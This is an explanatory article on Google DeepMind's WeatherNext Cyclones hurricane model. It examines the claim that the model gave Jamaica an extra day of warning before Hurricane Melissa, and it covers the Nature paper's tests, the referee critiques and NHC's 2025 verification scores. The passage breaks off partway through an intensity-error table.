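# WeatherNext Cyclones in use: hurricane forecasters, disaster planners and the extra day before Hurricane Melissa

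## Hurricane warnings and the claim of an extra day

WeatherNext Cyclones is an artificial intelligence model, built by Google DeepMind and Google Research, that forecasts tropical cyclones, called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific. It predicts where each storm's centre will go, how strong its winds will become and how far they will reach, up to 15 days ahead. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) in Miami, which issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, consulted it in the 2025 and 2026 seasons. Its best-known case is Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. Google has since claimed that the model gave Jamaica an extra day of warning.

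Melissa became a tropical storm south of Haiti on 21 October 2025. It came ashore near New Hope, in southwestern Jamaica, at 17:25 UTC (12:25 p.m. local time) on 28 October, with sustained winds of 160 knots (185 mph), equal to the strongest Atlantic landfall on record. It killed 45 people in Jamaica and caused about US$8.8 billion of damage there, about 41% of the country's yearly output, according to The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane*, a summary of NHC's final report on the storm. Kelly's live bulletin, *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025), put the landfall slightly earlier, at about 17:00 UTC. By then the only advice left for residents was to stay in an interior room, under a mattress, and to wear a helmet if they had one.

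### What Google and Gizmodo claimed

Google made the claim about Jamaica on its blog on 1 September 2026, in *Ask a Scientist*, Hunt's (2026) interview with Ferran Alet, a DeepMind researcher who helped develop the WeatherNext models. Alet said the model's confident predictions had helped NHC warn that Melissa would grow from a Category 1 storm into a Category 5, and that the "additional day of warning" had allowed the Jamaican authorities to make "life-saving emergency preparations". Alet did not say what the preparations were, who made them, or how anyone had measured the extra day.

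Four weeks later the technology news site Gizmodo gave the model one of its ten Science Fair awards, which are chosen by its editors (Dvorsky, 2026, *The Winners of the 2026 Gizmodo Science Fair*). The article on the model (Lapointe, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Hurricane Forecast Model Provides a Whole Extra Day of Warning*) praised it for giving "forecasters an extra day of warning". Lapointe reported that the model had allowed NHC to predict Melissa's rapid strengthening and its landfall in Jamaica with about 80% confidence five days ahead and nearly 100% three days ahead, and linked to Google DeepMind's own account of the storm. Lapointe describes the extra day as a gain for forecasters and uses Melissa as an example of early confidence, so the award is not separate evidence that Jamaica gained 24 hours.

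The extra day comes from research on many storms. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the August announcement of the team's paper in *Nature*, reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The same announcement credits the model with helping NHC to issue an advance warning for Melissa, which gave teams on the ground "critical time to prepare", but it doesn't specify how many hours they gained. Alet's answer in September seems to have combined the two statements, presenting an average over past storms as an extra day that Jamaica received before Melissa.

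Other coverage was more careful. The Florida public broadcaster WGCU, reporting on the same research in August, said only that the extra day "could influence" evacuation decisions on the Gulf Coast (*Hurricane model developed by Google boosted with artificial intelligence showing promise*, 2026).

### Accuracy, warning and preparation

"An extra day" can mean that the model forecast equally well a day further ahead, that officials issued warnings a day earlier, or that people spent an extra day preparing, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

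If an older model's two-day forecasts miss a storm's position by 100 km on average, and a newer model's three-day forecasts miss by the same average distance, the newer model has a 24-hour lead-time gain in accuracy. The gain is based on average errors, so the newer model may still have done worse on some storms. It also doesn't measure when anyone issued a forecast.

An official warning gains a day if it goes out 24 hours sooner than it would have without the model. That is much harder to establish, because nobody can look up what NHC would have forecast in October 2025 with one model fewer. The evidence has to come from the dated forecasts, what other models were predicting at the same hour, and the forecasters' own explanations. *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), from the Miami television station Local 10, reports that the model gave NHC forecasters extra confidence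 to issue unusually aggressive forecasts in the days before Melissa. A more aggressive forecast issued at the usual hour is not an earlier one, but it might also give officials more time. An official who waits for a Category 4 forecast before acting can act sooner if forecasters are willing to predict Category 4 sooner.

Formal alerts are even less likely to come a whole day earlier, because they run on a fixed timetable. NHC normally issues a hurricane watch for a US coast about 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds, and a hurricane warning about 36 hours before. It times the alerts to those winds because they make work outdoors dangerous. A more accurate model doesn't change these intervals, but it makes the alert more likely to cover the right stretch of coast.

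An extra day of warning improves preparation only if people use it. Melissa struck on a Tuesday. A household that heard about a Category 5 forecast on Saturday instead of Sunday, but still boarded up its windows on Monday, would have been no better prepared. Preparation can also come before the warning, since a disaster agency can start moving supplies on a vague early forecast, days before any formal watch.

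### What the forecasts measure

Forecasters judge hurricane forecasts mainly by their errors in track and intensity. The track is the path of the storm's centre, and track error is the distance between the centre's forecast and actual positions. Intensity is the maximum sustained wind, the highest one-minute average at 10 metres above the surface, and intensity error is the difference between the forecast and actual wind speeds. Forecasters usually give these speeds in knots (one knot is about 1.15 mph).

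The Saffir-Simpson scale sorts hurricanes by that wind speed:

| Category | Knots | Miles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64–82 | 74–95 |
| 2 | 83–95 | 96–110 |
| 3 | 96–112 | 111–129 |
| 4 | 113–136 | 130–156 |
| 5 | 137 or more | 157 or more |

A storm of Category 3 or higher is a "major hurricane". The scale does not account for rain or storm surge, a serious omission for an island with steep hills and a low coast. Melissa dropped 817 mm of rain on Knock Patrick, Jamaica, and raised the sea 2.1 to 3.3 metres above its normal level, but neither affected its category.

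Rapid intensification is a rise in maximum sustained wind of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Melissa gained 55 knots in a day and 105 knots in three, according to NHC specialist Reinhart in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*. The minimum winds for Category 1 and Category 5 hurricanes are only 73 knots apart. A storm that strengthens this fast can look harmless for most of the time people have to prepare. Hurricane Otis did so in 2023. As Lapointe recounted, physics-based models failed to predict its jump from tropical storm to Category 5, and it killed dozens of people on an unprepared Mexican coast.

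Predicting both a storm's track and its intensity well with a single model has long been difficult. Broad air currents steer a storm, so a coarse global model can predict its track well. Small-scale processes near the core drive its intensity, so forecasters have relied on finer regional models to predict that. WeatherNext Cyclones predicts both well from input data on a 28 by 28 km grid. Melissa's eye was about 19 km across on the day before landfall, small enough to fit inside one grid square. How the model predicts intensity so well from such coarse data is an open question, as Google DeepMind acknowledges.

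A single forecast doesn't show how far to trust it, so forecasters use an ensemble, a set of differing forecasts of the same storm, called members. Google's system produced 50 members at a time in 2025. If 40 of them bring a storm to Jamaica at Category 4 or above, the forecast probability is 80%. That figure is reliable only if, over many forecasts, events the model gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time.

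An ensemble of 50 forecasts is too small to capture rare outcomes reliably. If a disaster has a true chance of 1 in 200, a perfectly calibrated ensemble of 50 will contain no example of it nearly four times out of five. An ensemble of 1,000 will contain about five examples, which is the argument for the larger ensemble that Google introduced in 2026.

Forecasters also average the forecasts of different models and call the result a consensus. If one model puts the storm 60 km east of where it ends up and another puts it 40 km west, the average misses by 10 km. Some consensus forecasts give more weight to models with better records, or correct for the models' known biases. This matters for the extra day because a forecaster who already has a good consensus gains less from a new model than a comparison with any single older model suggests.

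### From observations to evacuation orders

A hurricane warning starts with measurements from aircraft and from satellites, which cover a wider area. On the morning of 27 October, the day before landfall, two aircraft flew into Melissa and released dropsondes, instruments that take readings as they fall. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 25* (2025) reports that the readings supported a wind speed estimate of 145 knots and that the central pressure had fallen to about 908 millibars.

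The Meteorological Service of Jamaica operates a weather radar at Coopers Hill that was unreliable for years. Williams (2026), in *A clearer view of danger*, described mechanical setbacks and long interruptions before a US$2.45 million replacement came into service, and Jamaica Gleaner's *Jamaica strengthens capacity to monitor severe weather systems* (2026) reported the full restoration a year after Melissa. Radar shows rain over and around the island, which helps with forecasts for the next few hours but has little bearing on a forecast five days out.

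Computer models such as WeatherNext Cyclones turn the measurements into what forecasters call guidance, model output they consult before writing their own forecasts. WeatherNext Cyclones produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's specialised chips, which makes large ensembles practical. But guidance is not a public warning, and Google DeepMind refers readers to their national weather service for warnings.

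An NHC forecaster then weighs the guidance and writes the official forecast. According to the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Tropical Cyclone Text Product Descriptions*, new forecasts go out every six hours, at 03:00, 09:00, 15:00 and 21:00 UTC, with special issues when something changes sharply. Each one gives the storm's expected position and wind at eight points between 12 and 120 hours ahead. A Public Advisory gives the essentials in plain language and lists the watches and warnings in force. A separate Discussion explains the forecaster's reasoning, often describes the models and may state how confident the forecaster is. The Discussions are the best available record of how much a particular model mattered, because forecasters wrote them before they knew how the storm would turn out.

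The official track and intensity forecast stops at 120 hours, so it leaves out anything a model predicts for the sixth day or later, however good the prediction is. Alet told Hunt that weather agencies are looking to extend their public forecasts from five days to seven. If they do, some of the gain in accuracy could lead to earlier warnings.

NHC also works for countries beyond the United States. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, has made it the regional centre for hurricanes. *Working Together and Saving Lives* (2022), a presentation by NHC's parent agency, NOAA, refers to a regional Hurricane Operational Plan that sets out each member's responsibilities. The sources differ slightly on who issues a watch. According to a WMO presentation (2021), NHC issues watches and warnings for the region "in close coordination with the members". Older slides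 on the website of AMPATH (2018), a research computer network, describe NHC as coordinating them and list Jamaica among the countries with warning responsibility. NHC's product guide fits the second version better, since it lists announcing changes to watches and warnings "made by other countries" as one purpose of a storm update. So when an NHC advisory shows a hurricane watch for Jamaica, Jamaica made the decision, while NHC supplied the forecast and passed the alert on.

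In Jamaica, the Meteorological Service tracks the storm, interprets the NHC forecast for the island and issues national alerts. The Office of Disaster Preparedness and Emergency Management (ODPEM) coordinates shelters, relief supplies and evacuations with local authorities, but the government issues any evacuation order. Each of these bodies can save or lose time. The extra day gained by NHC is lost if the Meteorological Service waits for one more forecast before issuing an alert, or if the evacuation buses leave late.

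Cuba, where Melissa arrived the next day, divided the work similarly. Its national forecast centre sent regular updates to Civil Defense, which evacuated nearly 700,000 people, according to WMO's *Category 5 Hurricane Melissa hits Jamaica and Caribbean islands*. WMO reported no deaths in Cuba at the time, but NHC later counted one. Melissa had weakened to Category 3 by the time it reached the Cuban coast, so the difference between Cuba's one death and Jamaica's 45 doesn't show which country prepared better.

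## Tests on past storms: what the extra day measures

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, by Alet, Andersson and colleagues, published in *Nature* in August 2026, reports the research behind the extra day. It compares WeatherNext Cyclones' errors on the storms of 2023 and 2024 with those of the leading models of the time. Most of the authors work at Google, but four are at NHC and two at the UK Met Office, so some of the people testing the model worked for agencies that use it.

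### How the model makes a forecast

A forecast starts from two snapshots of the global atmosphere, six hours apart. Each is an analysis, an estimate of the state of the weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining recent observations with a physics-based model. It gives temperature, humidity, wind and other quantities at 13 levels of the atmosphere, plus conditions at the surface. The grid covers the globe with roughly a million points, about 28 km apart.

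A neural network uses the two snapshots to calculate the weather six hours later. It then uses that result as its newest snapshot and calculates the next six hours. After 60 steps, it has a 15-day forecast.

Each step also produces a set of maps that describe cyclones. To train the network to draw them, the authors used the International Best Track Archive for Climate Stewardship (IBTrACS), a table that lists each storm's position, wind and pressure through its life. It also lists the storm's wind radii, the distances that winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots reach in each of four quadrants around the centre. The authors converted this table into maps on the 28 km grid. One map marks the storm's centre with a smooth peak. The others show the wind speed, pressure and radii near that centre and are blank elsewhere. When the network draws these maps for a future storm, a separate program called the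 tracker follows the peak from step to step and reads off the storm's strength and size.

Training began with ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, for the years 1979 to early 2018. Later training added the storm maps, and the last stage replaced ERA5 with the analyses that ECMWF produces in real time. Even in that stage, the training sequences covered at most eight steps, or two days, so a five-day forecast depends on the steps staying realistic well beyond that length.

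The weather data come to nearly 20 terabytes, while the archive holds fewer than 5,000 storms. The authors trained on both together mainly because of this imbalance. In their replies to the referees, published in the journal's *Peer Review File*, they argue that a network trained only to turn weather into cyclone data would have too few examples, and that patterns learned from ordinary weather carry over to storms.

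The ensemble comes from a design called a Functional Generative Network. At each step, and separately for each member, the computer draws 32 random numbers and uses them to adjust settings throughout the network. Because the same 32 numbers affect the whole globe, each member is a coherent version of the weather. In one member, for example, a stronger area of high pressure might push the storm further west. The members come from four separately trained copies of the network, to allow for flaws in any one copy. However, every member starts from the same snapshots, so the ensemble doesn't directly represent errors in the analysis.

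The members also have to differ by the right amount. For this the authors trained the network to minimise a standard measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the value that occurred, X and X′ are two members' forecasts of it, and E is an average over members. The first term falls as the members get closer to y. The second lowers the score when the members differ, so the network can't do well by producing 50 nearly identical forecasts of an uncertain outcome.

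WeatherNext Cyclones makes one pass through its network for each step of a forecast, compared with about 40 for GenCast, Google's previous AI ensemble, and runs about eight times faster overall.

### Strong winds from a coarse grid

AI weather models were already good at predicting where cyclones would go, but less good at predicting how strong they would be. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a "persistent tendency to underestimate storm strength". The grid is a large part of the problem, because a hurricane's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye and a single value for a 28 km square smooths them out.

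The usual remedy is a finer grid. Hosansky (2025), in *Scientists eye hurricanes, rainfall in global high-def*, reported on simulations of Typhoon Ragasa at two resolutions. The 3.75 km simulation reproduced the contrast between extreme rain on one side of Taiwan's mountains and near-dry conditions on the other, while the 15 km one blurred it. HAFS, the US government's regional hurricane model, uses a 2 km grid that follows the storm's centre. Specialists had good reason to expect a model with 28 km data to do badly on intensity.

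Google DeepMind describes its data as 100 times coarser than those of traditional models. It must be comparing areas, since a 28 km square is only 14 times as wide as a 2 km square. The researchers also trained a small version of the model on a 111 km grid, and it still beat most earlier models, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

This is partly because WeatherNext Cyclones estimates a storm's wind speed from the whole pattern of the surrounding atmosphere, not from the wind on its weather grid. It learned from IBTrACS which patterns went with which recorded winds. Its estimate can be far higher than any wind on the grid. One referee objected that the paper's first draft blurred this distinction and seemed to claim that the model simulates the storm's core. The authors agreed to say that it "infers" a storm's properties.

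The same referee asked why the network had to learn weather and cyclones together, since the cyclone maps play no part in calculating the next step. The authors ran two further comparisons on storms from 2023. In the first, they added cyclone data to the training but still located storms conventionally, from the forecast weather. Track errors fell slightly in forecasts about five to seven days ahead, and intensity errors hardly changed. In the second, they used the same network but took each storm's strength from the cyclone maps, and intensity errors fell consistently.

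So most of the gain in intensity forecasting comes from having an output trained directly on recorded storms, which a separate network could also have. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) applied a second neural network to the output of existing AI weather models and obtained well-calibrated intensity forecasts. Another referee pointed the authors to work of this type. They cited it, but supported joint training with the comparisons above and with GenCast's results. The only correction to GenCast's winds was a simple formula, fitted to past storms, that estimates wind speed from central pressure. A neural network correcting a good weather model might still do as well as joint training.

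### The storms of 2023 and 2024

The authors retrained the model for each test year. The version that forecast the 2023 storms had training data up to the end of 2022, and the 2024 version had one more year, so neither had any data from the season it was forecasting. For the true positions and winds they used the US agencies' values in IBTrACS. These were the main rivals:

| Rival | Type | Compared on |
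|---|---|---|
| ENS | ECMWF's physics-based global ensemble, on a 9 km grid since June 2023 | Track, intensity, wind radii |
| HAFS | US regional hurricane model for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific | Track, intensity, wind radii |
| GenCast | Google's earlier AI ensemble | Track, intensity |

ENS was the strongest baseline for track, and HAFS was the strongest for intensity and wind radii. The scores for both ensembles and for WeatherNext Cyclones are based on the average of each one's members.

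The main comparison follows NHC's rules for scoring. A forecast for a given hour counts only if the storm still existed then and every model in the comparison had predicted that it would. The scoring also allows for delay. A model run takes hours to arrive, so forecasters use an earlier run and shift it to match the storm's current position and strength. ENS usually reaches them 12 hours late, but the authors treated it as six hours late, the same as their own model, so the improvement over ENS looks smaller than it would be in practice.

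The comparison with HAFS and three other regional models covers 718 forecasts at one day ahead, 530 at two days, 390 at three, 292 at four and 216 at five. The number of storms is much smaller, because a long-lived hurricane produces a new forecast every six hours. Successive forecasts of one storm tend to have similar errors, so the significance tests resampled whole storms.

WeatherNext Cyclones had smaller average track errors than every physics-based model at every lead time from one to five days. Its intensity errors were the smallest at almost every lead time. It also predicted all three wind radii more accurately than the regional models. At three days, its track error averaged about 100 km and its intensity error about 11 knots, according to Google DeepMind's charts.

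The track result fits with the model's performance on the ordinary weather that steers storms. In tests on 2023 weather, the model scored better than ENS on 99.2% of the combinations of variable (such as wind or temperature), height and lead time, by an average of 10.8%.

### How a smaller error becomes a day

To convert errors into time, Alet and colleagues choose a size of error and find how far ahead each model can forecast before its average error reaches that size. The lead-time gain is the difference:

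G(e) = T_new(e) − T_old(e)

T(e) is the lead time at which a model's average error reaches e. If that falls between two forecast steps, the authors interpolate.

In the headline claim, e is about 100 km, the new model's average track error at 72 hours. Google DeepMind says earlier models had errors of that size at 48 hours. The gain is 72 − 48 = 24 hours, or one day.

The authors give exact gains for larger errors. They also calculated how much two physics-based models had improved over about a decade, as a yardstick:

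| Comparison | Error chosen | Lead-time gain |
|---|---|---|
| Track: ENS in 2015–2024 against ENS in 2005–2014 | 300 km | about 22 hours |
| Track: WeatherNext Cyclones against ENS, 2023–2024 | 300 km | 27 hours |
| Intensity: HWRF in 2019–2024 against HWRF in 2009–2014 | 15 knots | about 31 hours |
| Intensity: WeatherNext Cyclones against HWRF, 2023–2024 | 15 knots | 40 hours |

HWRF is an older US hurricane model, which the authors chose because it has the longest record. Newer models such as HAFS have superseded it, so the 40 hours don't measure the gain over the best available model.

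The 40-hour gain in intensity forecasts corresponds to an error reduction of only 4 knots, which would rarely change a decision. Average intensity errors grow slowly as forecasts reach further ahead, so even a small reduction equals many hours. Track errors grow faster, and the 27-hour gain there corresponds to a drop in error from 300 km to about 200 km, a difference an emergency manager would notice on a map of the coast.

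The table is the basis for Google's statement that the model achieved a decade's progress at once. Alet told Hunt that forecasts had historically improved by about a day of accuracy per decade, which agrees with the 22 hours for ENS. But WeatherNext Cyclones learned from ECMWF's analyses and starts every forecast from one, so its 27-hour gain builds on the same decades of work on satellites and physics-based models.

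NHC forecasters were not relying on ENS or HWRF alone, so the authors also added WeatherNext Cyclones to the consensus models that NHC uses for track and intensity. The intensity consensus improved at lead times up to five days, and one referee wrote that the addition "greatly improves" the skill of both consensuses. This improvement is closer to what NHC gained than the 24-hour claim, which doesn't refer to it.

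These averages can't show how well the model will do on a particular storm. When the authors mapped the errors by location, they found a few cases where the new model was much worse than ENS, and more where HAFS had the smaller intensity error. In reply to a referee, they also reported that the model's intensity errors grew with the storm's actual strength, with correlations of about 0.38 to 0.50. The average error of 11 knots comes mostly from weaker storms, so the error for a hurricane like Melissa would probably be larger.

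They found no significant link between a storm's strength and the model's advantage over HAFS, and concluded that the advantage is uniform from weak storms to major hurricanes. That conclusion is a little too strong, because Category 5 storms are rare in any two seasons and the absence of a significant correlation is weak evidence about them. Still, these tests show no sign that the advantage disappears when storms become dangerous.

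The tests are less informative about predicting rapid intensification several days ahead, the achievement that made Melissa's forecast remarkable. Following NHC's practice, the authors scored predictions of rapid intensification only for the first 24 hours of each forecast. Within that period, the model often had fewer false alarms than the leading operational models when detecting the same share of events. The paper does not report how often the model correctly predicts rapid intensification three days ahead. The ordinary intensity scores cover forecasts that far ahead, but they combine such cases with many storms whose strength changed little.

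The tests also can't show that any warning would have gone out sooner, because the authors ran most of these forecasts after the seasons had ended and no official acted on them.

### What the referees questioned

*Nature* sent the paper, which then called the model CycloneCast, to five referees, two of whom reviewed it jointly with colleagues. The reviews were favourable overall. One referee had already examined the model's live forecasts independently and found them better than existing models at predicting intensity and rapid intensification. But several of the referees' objections affect how far the extra day can be relied on.

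One was about the fairness of comparing a single HAFS forecast with the average of 50 from WeatherNext Cyclones. Averaging cancels out some of the random errors, so an ensemble average will tend to beat a single run of an equally good model. The authors accepted that this advantage is "systematic", but defended the comparison because forecasters use ensemble averages in this way and NHC scores them alongside single forecasts. That is a good answer for a forecaster choosing between the two, but some of the gain over HAFS comes from the model needing little enough computing to run 50 times, and the tests don't separate this from the quality of each run.

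Another referee worried about counting only storms that every model predicted, because a model could score well by forecasting the easy storms and missing the rest. The referee asked for each model's hit rate. The authors declined, saying that the US government does not always run HAFS for every storm and a missing run would look like a miss. They pointed to a second set of tests that includes false alarms and storms that had yet to form. Those tests compare WeatherNext Cyclones with ENS and GenCast, so they don't answer the referee's question for HAFS.

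The same referee noticed that the paper claimed to forecast 15 days ahead but offered little evidence beyond five. The authors replied that few cyclones last long enough to test longer forecasts. They score tracks and intensity up to seven days, and the probability of a strike up to ten, where ENS's cyclone tracks end. Only their scores for general weather run to 15 days, so the last five days of the cyclone forecast have no published test. This matters little for the claim of an extra day, which concerns days two to five.

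A more technical objection was that the training score treats each place and variable separately. In principle, a model could give the right odds of strong wind in Kingston and in Montego Bay but badly misjudge the odds of strong wind in both at once. The researchers added tests of regional averages and maximums over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across. WeatherNext Cyclones beat GenCast in every comparison of averages and in 99% of the comparisons of maximums. The researchers also acknowledged small artefacts in the forecast fields, at the spacing of the network's internal mesh.

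Referees also asked for changes that the authors didn't make. The authors declined to score the model's predictions of where and when cyclones form, because records of cyclone formation are unreliable. For similar reasons, they left out the radius of maximum wind, which helps to predict storm surge, although they showed the referees results in which the model beat HAFS and ENS. The cyclone tests also leave out rain, which one referee named as an area that still needs work.

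Between the first draft and the final text, the authors dropped the claim to have "overcome" the problem of cyclone forecasting, expanded their discussion of what remains to be done, and published GenCast's results with and without the pressure-based correction. They also added scores for the 2025 season, although no referee had requested them.

### The version that forecast Melissa

Google's descriptions of the model leave some doubt about what NHC was using in late October 2025. Google DeepMind says that WeatherNext Cyclones ran during the hurricane season and that WeatherNext 2, "a later update", became operational in October. But its product page, *WeatherNext 2*, attributes the year's cyclone forecasts to "an experimental version of WeatherNext 2". Google's launch announcement, *WeatherNext 2*, also links the new model to the company's experimental cyclone predictions. Google's *Release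 notes* list an initial public release on 3 October, 18 days before Melissa became a tropical storm.

According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Alet and colleagues began publishing live forecasts from WeatherNext Cyclones on a public website, Weather Lab, on 12 June 2025. They kept the same neural network all season but replaced the tracker on 25 September, and used the new combination for the rest of the year. The forecasts for Melissa therefore came from WeatherNext Cyclones with the newer tracker.

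Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones*, the documentation for an unofficial adaptation of the released model, also identifies WeatherNext Cyclones as the model that ran live in the 2025 Atlantic season under the name FNV3, with GDMI as NHC's adjusted version. It says WeatherNext Cyclones' training data ends in 2024. The names are easy to confuse because, according to the documentation, WeatherNext 2 has the same architecture and differs only in its training runs and in predicting winds at 100 metres.

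The old tracker averaged values from around the storm's centre, which smoothed the forecast winds and, even more, the wind radii. The new one reads values at the exact position of the centre. Forecasters in July and August 2025 therefore had less accurate intensity guidance than the *Nature* tests suggest. By the time of Melissa, they had the tracker used in those tests, with a network retrained on one more year of data. The live tracker still differed slightly because it had to start from real-time estimates of the storm's position, while the tests started from the IBTrACS record.

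### A thousand members and open weights

The Melissa forecasts came from an ensemble of 50, although Google DeepMind's announcement mentions the storm when describing the later ensemble of 1,000. The network behind the larger ensemble works in the same way. For the smaller ensemble, the system makes 16 forecasts with each of four copies of the network and keeps 50 of the 64. For the larger one, it makes another 240 with each copy, for a total of 1,024, and keeps 1,000. This takes about 20 minutes on 256 of Google's specialised chips.

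The extra members help most with unlikely disasters. The measure used here is relative economic value, which compares what a user would save by following the forecast with what a perfect forecast would save. The user pays a cost C to protect against a loss L, and it makes sense to act when the probability of the event is above C/L. If protection costs $1,000 and the possible loss is $1 million, that threshold is 0.1%, or one member in 1,000, whereas the smallest nonzero probability 50 members can give is 2%.

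The *Peer Review File* reports that, for a user with that ratio, 1,000 members gave more value seven days ahead than 50 members did five days ahead, a gain of two days in this narrow sense. The result applies to users who can protect themselves very cheaply against very large losses, and it assumes that they always act at the best probability. The authors found that probability by trying every threshold on the test storms, which nobody can do in advance. Evacuating a town costs far more relative to the losses it prevents, so officials deciding whether to evacuate would gain less from the extra members.

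In August 2026 Google released the code and weights for WeatherNext Cyclones. Weights are the numbers that a network learns in training and needs to run. Anyone can use and adapt the code and weights, including commercially, if they give credit. Running one member of the full model takes about 50 GB of memory, but the small 111 km version runs in a free online notebook. WeatherNext 3 replaced WeatherNext Cyclones as Google's newest weather technology on 3 September, according to DataNorth's *Google Launches WeatherNext 3 and Lyria 3.5*.

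The release includes separate model weights trained on data ending in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Outside researchers can use the first two to repeat the *Nature* tests without giving the model any data from the test year. They can use the third to rerun the forecasts for Melissa and measure how far a consensus average moves without the model. That wouldn't show what an NHC forecaster would have written after seeing the weaker guidance.

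## Scores over whole seasons, 2025 and 2026

The *Nature* tests mostly ran the model on storms that were already over. In 2025 NHC had the model's forecasts while the storms were still at sea, and after the season it scored them the same way as its own. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) published the results on 30 March in the *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*. Readers can calculate from its tables how far the model was ahead of the consensus models and the forecasters, which Google's one-day figure doesn't include.

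### How NHC scores a forecast

After each storm, NHC draws up a "best track", its final estimate of the storm's position and strength at six-hour intervals. Specialists deliberately smooth out short wobbles, so the best track can lie 5 to 10 miles from where the eye was at a given moment. NHC measures all forecast errors against this track, and counts a forecast only if the storm was a tropical or subtropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the hour being forecast.

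Error alone is a poor guide to how well forecasters did, because some seasons are harder than others. NHC therefore also calculates skill, the percentage improvement over a deliberately simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

Here e_f is the error of the forecast and e_b is the error of the baseline. For track, the baseline is CLIPER5, a statistical model that knows the storm's recent motion and how past storms behaved, but nothing about the current atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official three-day forecast missed by 85.2 nautical miles on average and CLIPER5 by 293.6, so the official forecast had a skill of 71%. (A nautical mile is 1.85 km.)

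Forecast errors and skill can both rise in the same season. Official five-day intensity errors in the Atlantic were 50% larger in 2025 than in the previous five years, but the errors of the intensity baseline, Decay-SHIFOR5, rose by 90%, so official skill rose from 32% to 46%. Skill scores correct only roughly for how difficult a season is to forecast, especially at long range. Between 1990 and 2009, CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official track errors at one day, but only 23% at five days.

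NHC compares models only on cases that all of them forecast, a rule the *Nature* tests also followed. It leaves out any model available less than two-thirds of the time to keep the sample from becoming too small.

As in those tests, the scores also use shifted earlier runs for late models. For example, the 12:00 run of the GFS, the main US global model, arrives about an hour too late for the 15:00 UTC official forecast, so forecasters use the shifted 06:00 run. NHC calls the result an interpolated model, hence the "I" in GDMI. The older run can be up to 12 hours old, and the scores are not adjusted for its age. A model that runs more often therefore has an advantage, which forecasters benefit from too.

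### Track in 2025

These are the average track errors in nautical miles. HCCA is NHC's weighted and bias-corrected consensus, and TVCN is a plain average of several models. The ECMWF column gives the errors of the centre's single physics-based forecast.

| Atlantic | Official forecast | GDMI | HCCA | TVCN | ECMWF | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 h | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 23.0 | 22.4 | 193 |
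| 24 h | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 36.2 | 37.8 | 170 |
| 36 h | 41.9 | 34.8 | 43.2 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 155 |
| 48 h | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 65.2 | 135 |
| 60 h | 62.2 | 50.8 | 66.3 | 76.0 | 83.6 | 117 |
| 72 h | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 102.7 | 103 |
| 96 h | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 139.6 | 126.2 | 78 |
| 120 h | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 189.7 | 174.5 | 59 |

| Eastern Pacific | Official forecast | GDMI | HCCA | TVCN | ECMWF | Number of forecasts |
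|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 h | 18.0 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 17.5 | 21.1 | 180 |
| 24 h | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 26.8 | 35.1 | 157 |
| 36 h | 35.2 | 34.5 | 34.8 | 35.3 | 47.6 | 135 |
| 48 h | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 | 45.0 | 54.0 | 116 |
| 60 h | 46.7 | 42.0 | 49.7 | 55.2 | 60.2 | 99 |
| 72 h | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 | 64.7 | 71.0 | 87 |
| 96 h | 77.8 | 56.7 | 81.5 | 91.4 | 99.8 | 66 |
| 120 h | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 | 128.3 | 136.1 | 49 |

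Cangialosi and colleagues write that GDMI "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecast from 12 to 72 hours, which understates the difference. From 24 to 72 hours, GDMI's errors were 15 to 18% smaller than the official forecast's, a large margin given that the official forecast had itself beaten every consensus model in that range. "Slightly" makes more sense on the skill scale, where the official forecast scores 72% at three days and GDMI 77%. The National Hurricane Center's earlier summary, *NHC Verification Report 2025 Preview*, is even vaguer and says only that "a few experimental models" had smaller errors at some lead times.

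By day four, the Atlantic advantage had almost disappeared, and at five days GDMI was slightly less accurate than both the official forecast and HCCA. In the eastern Pacific, GDMI was no better than the rest for the first day and a half but then outperformed them, with errors 27% below the official forecast's at four days and 22% below at five, even though the official track forecasts broke accuracy records that season at every lead time from 24 to 120 hours.

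The samples are too small to support a physical explanation for why the model did well at short range in one ocean and at long range in the other. A ten-day storm provides about 20 five-day forecasts, so the 59 in the Atlantic may come from only a few storms. The tables also have no margins of error.

The samples also leave out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because GDMI was not yet available. Cangialosi and colleagues repeated the eastern Pacific comparison with those five storms included and GDMI left out, and found no notable change in how the official forecast ranked against the other models. This suggests that omitting the storms had little effect on that ranking, but it doesn't show how well GDMI would have forecast them.

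### Intensity in 2025

These are the average intensity errors, in knots. IVCN is a plain average of intensity models, and the HAFS row shows results for the "A" version of that regional model.

| | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic: official forecast | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| Atlantic: GDMI | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| Atlantic: HCCA | 9.2 | 14.9 | 17.7 | 19.5 | 21.3 |
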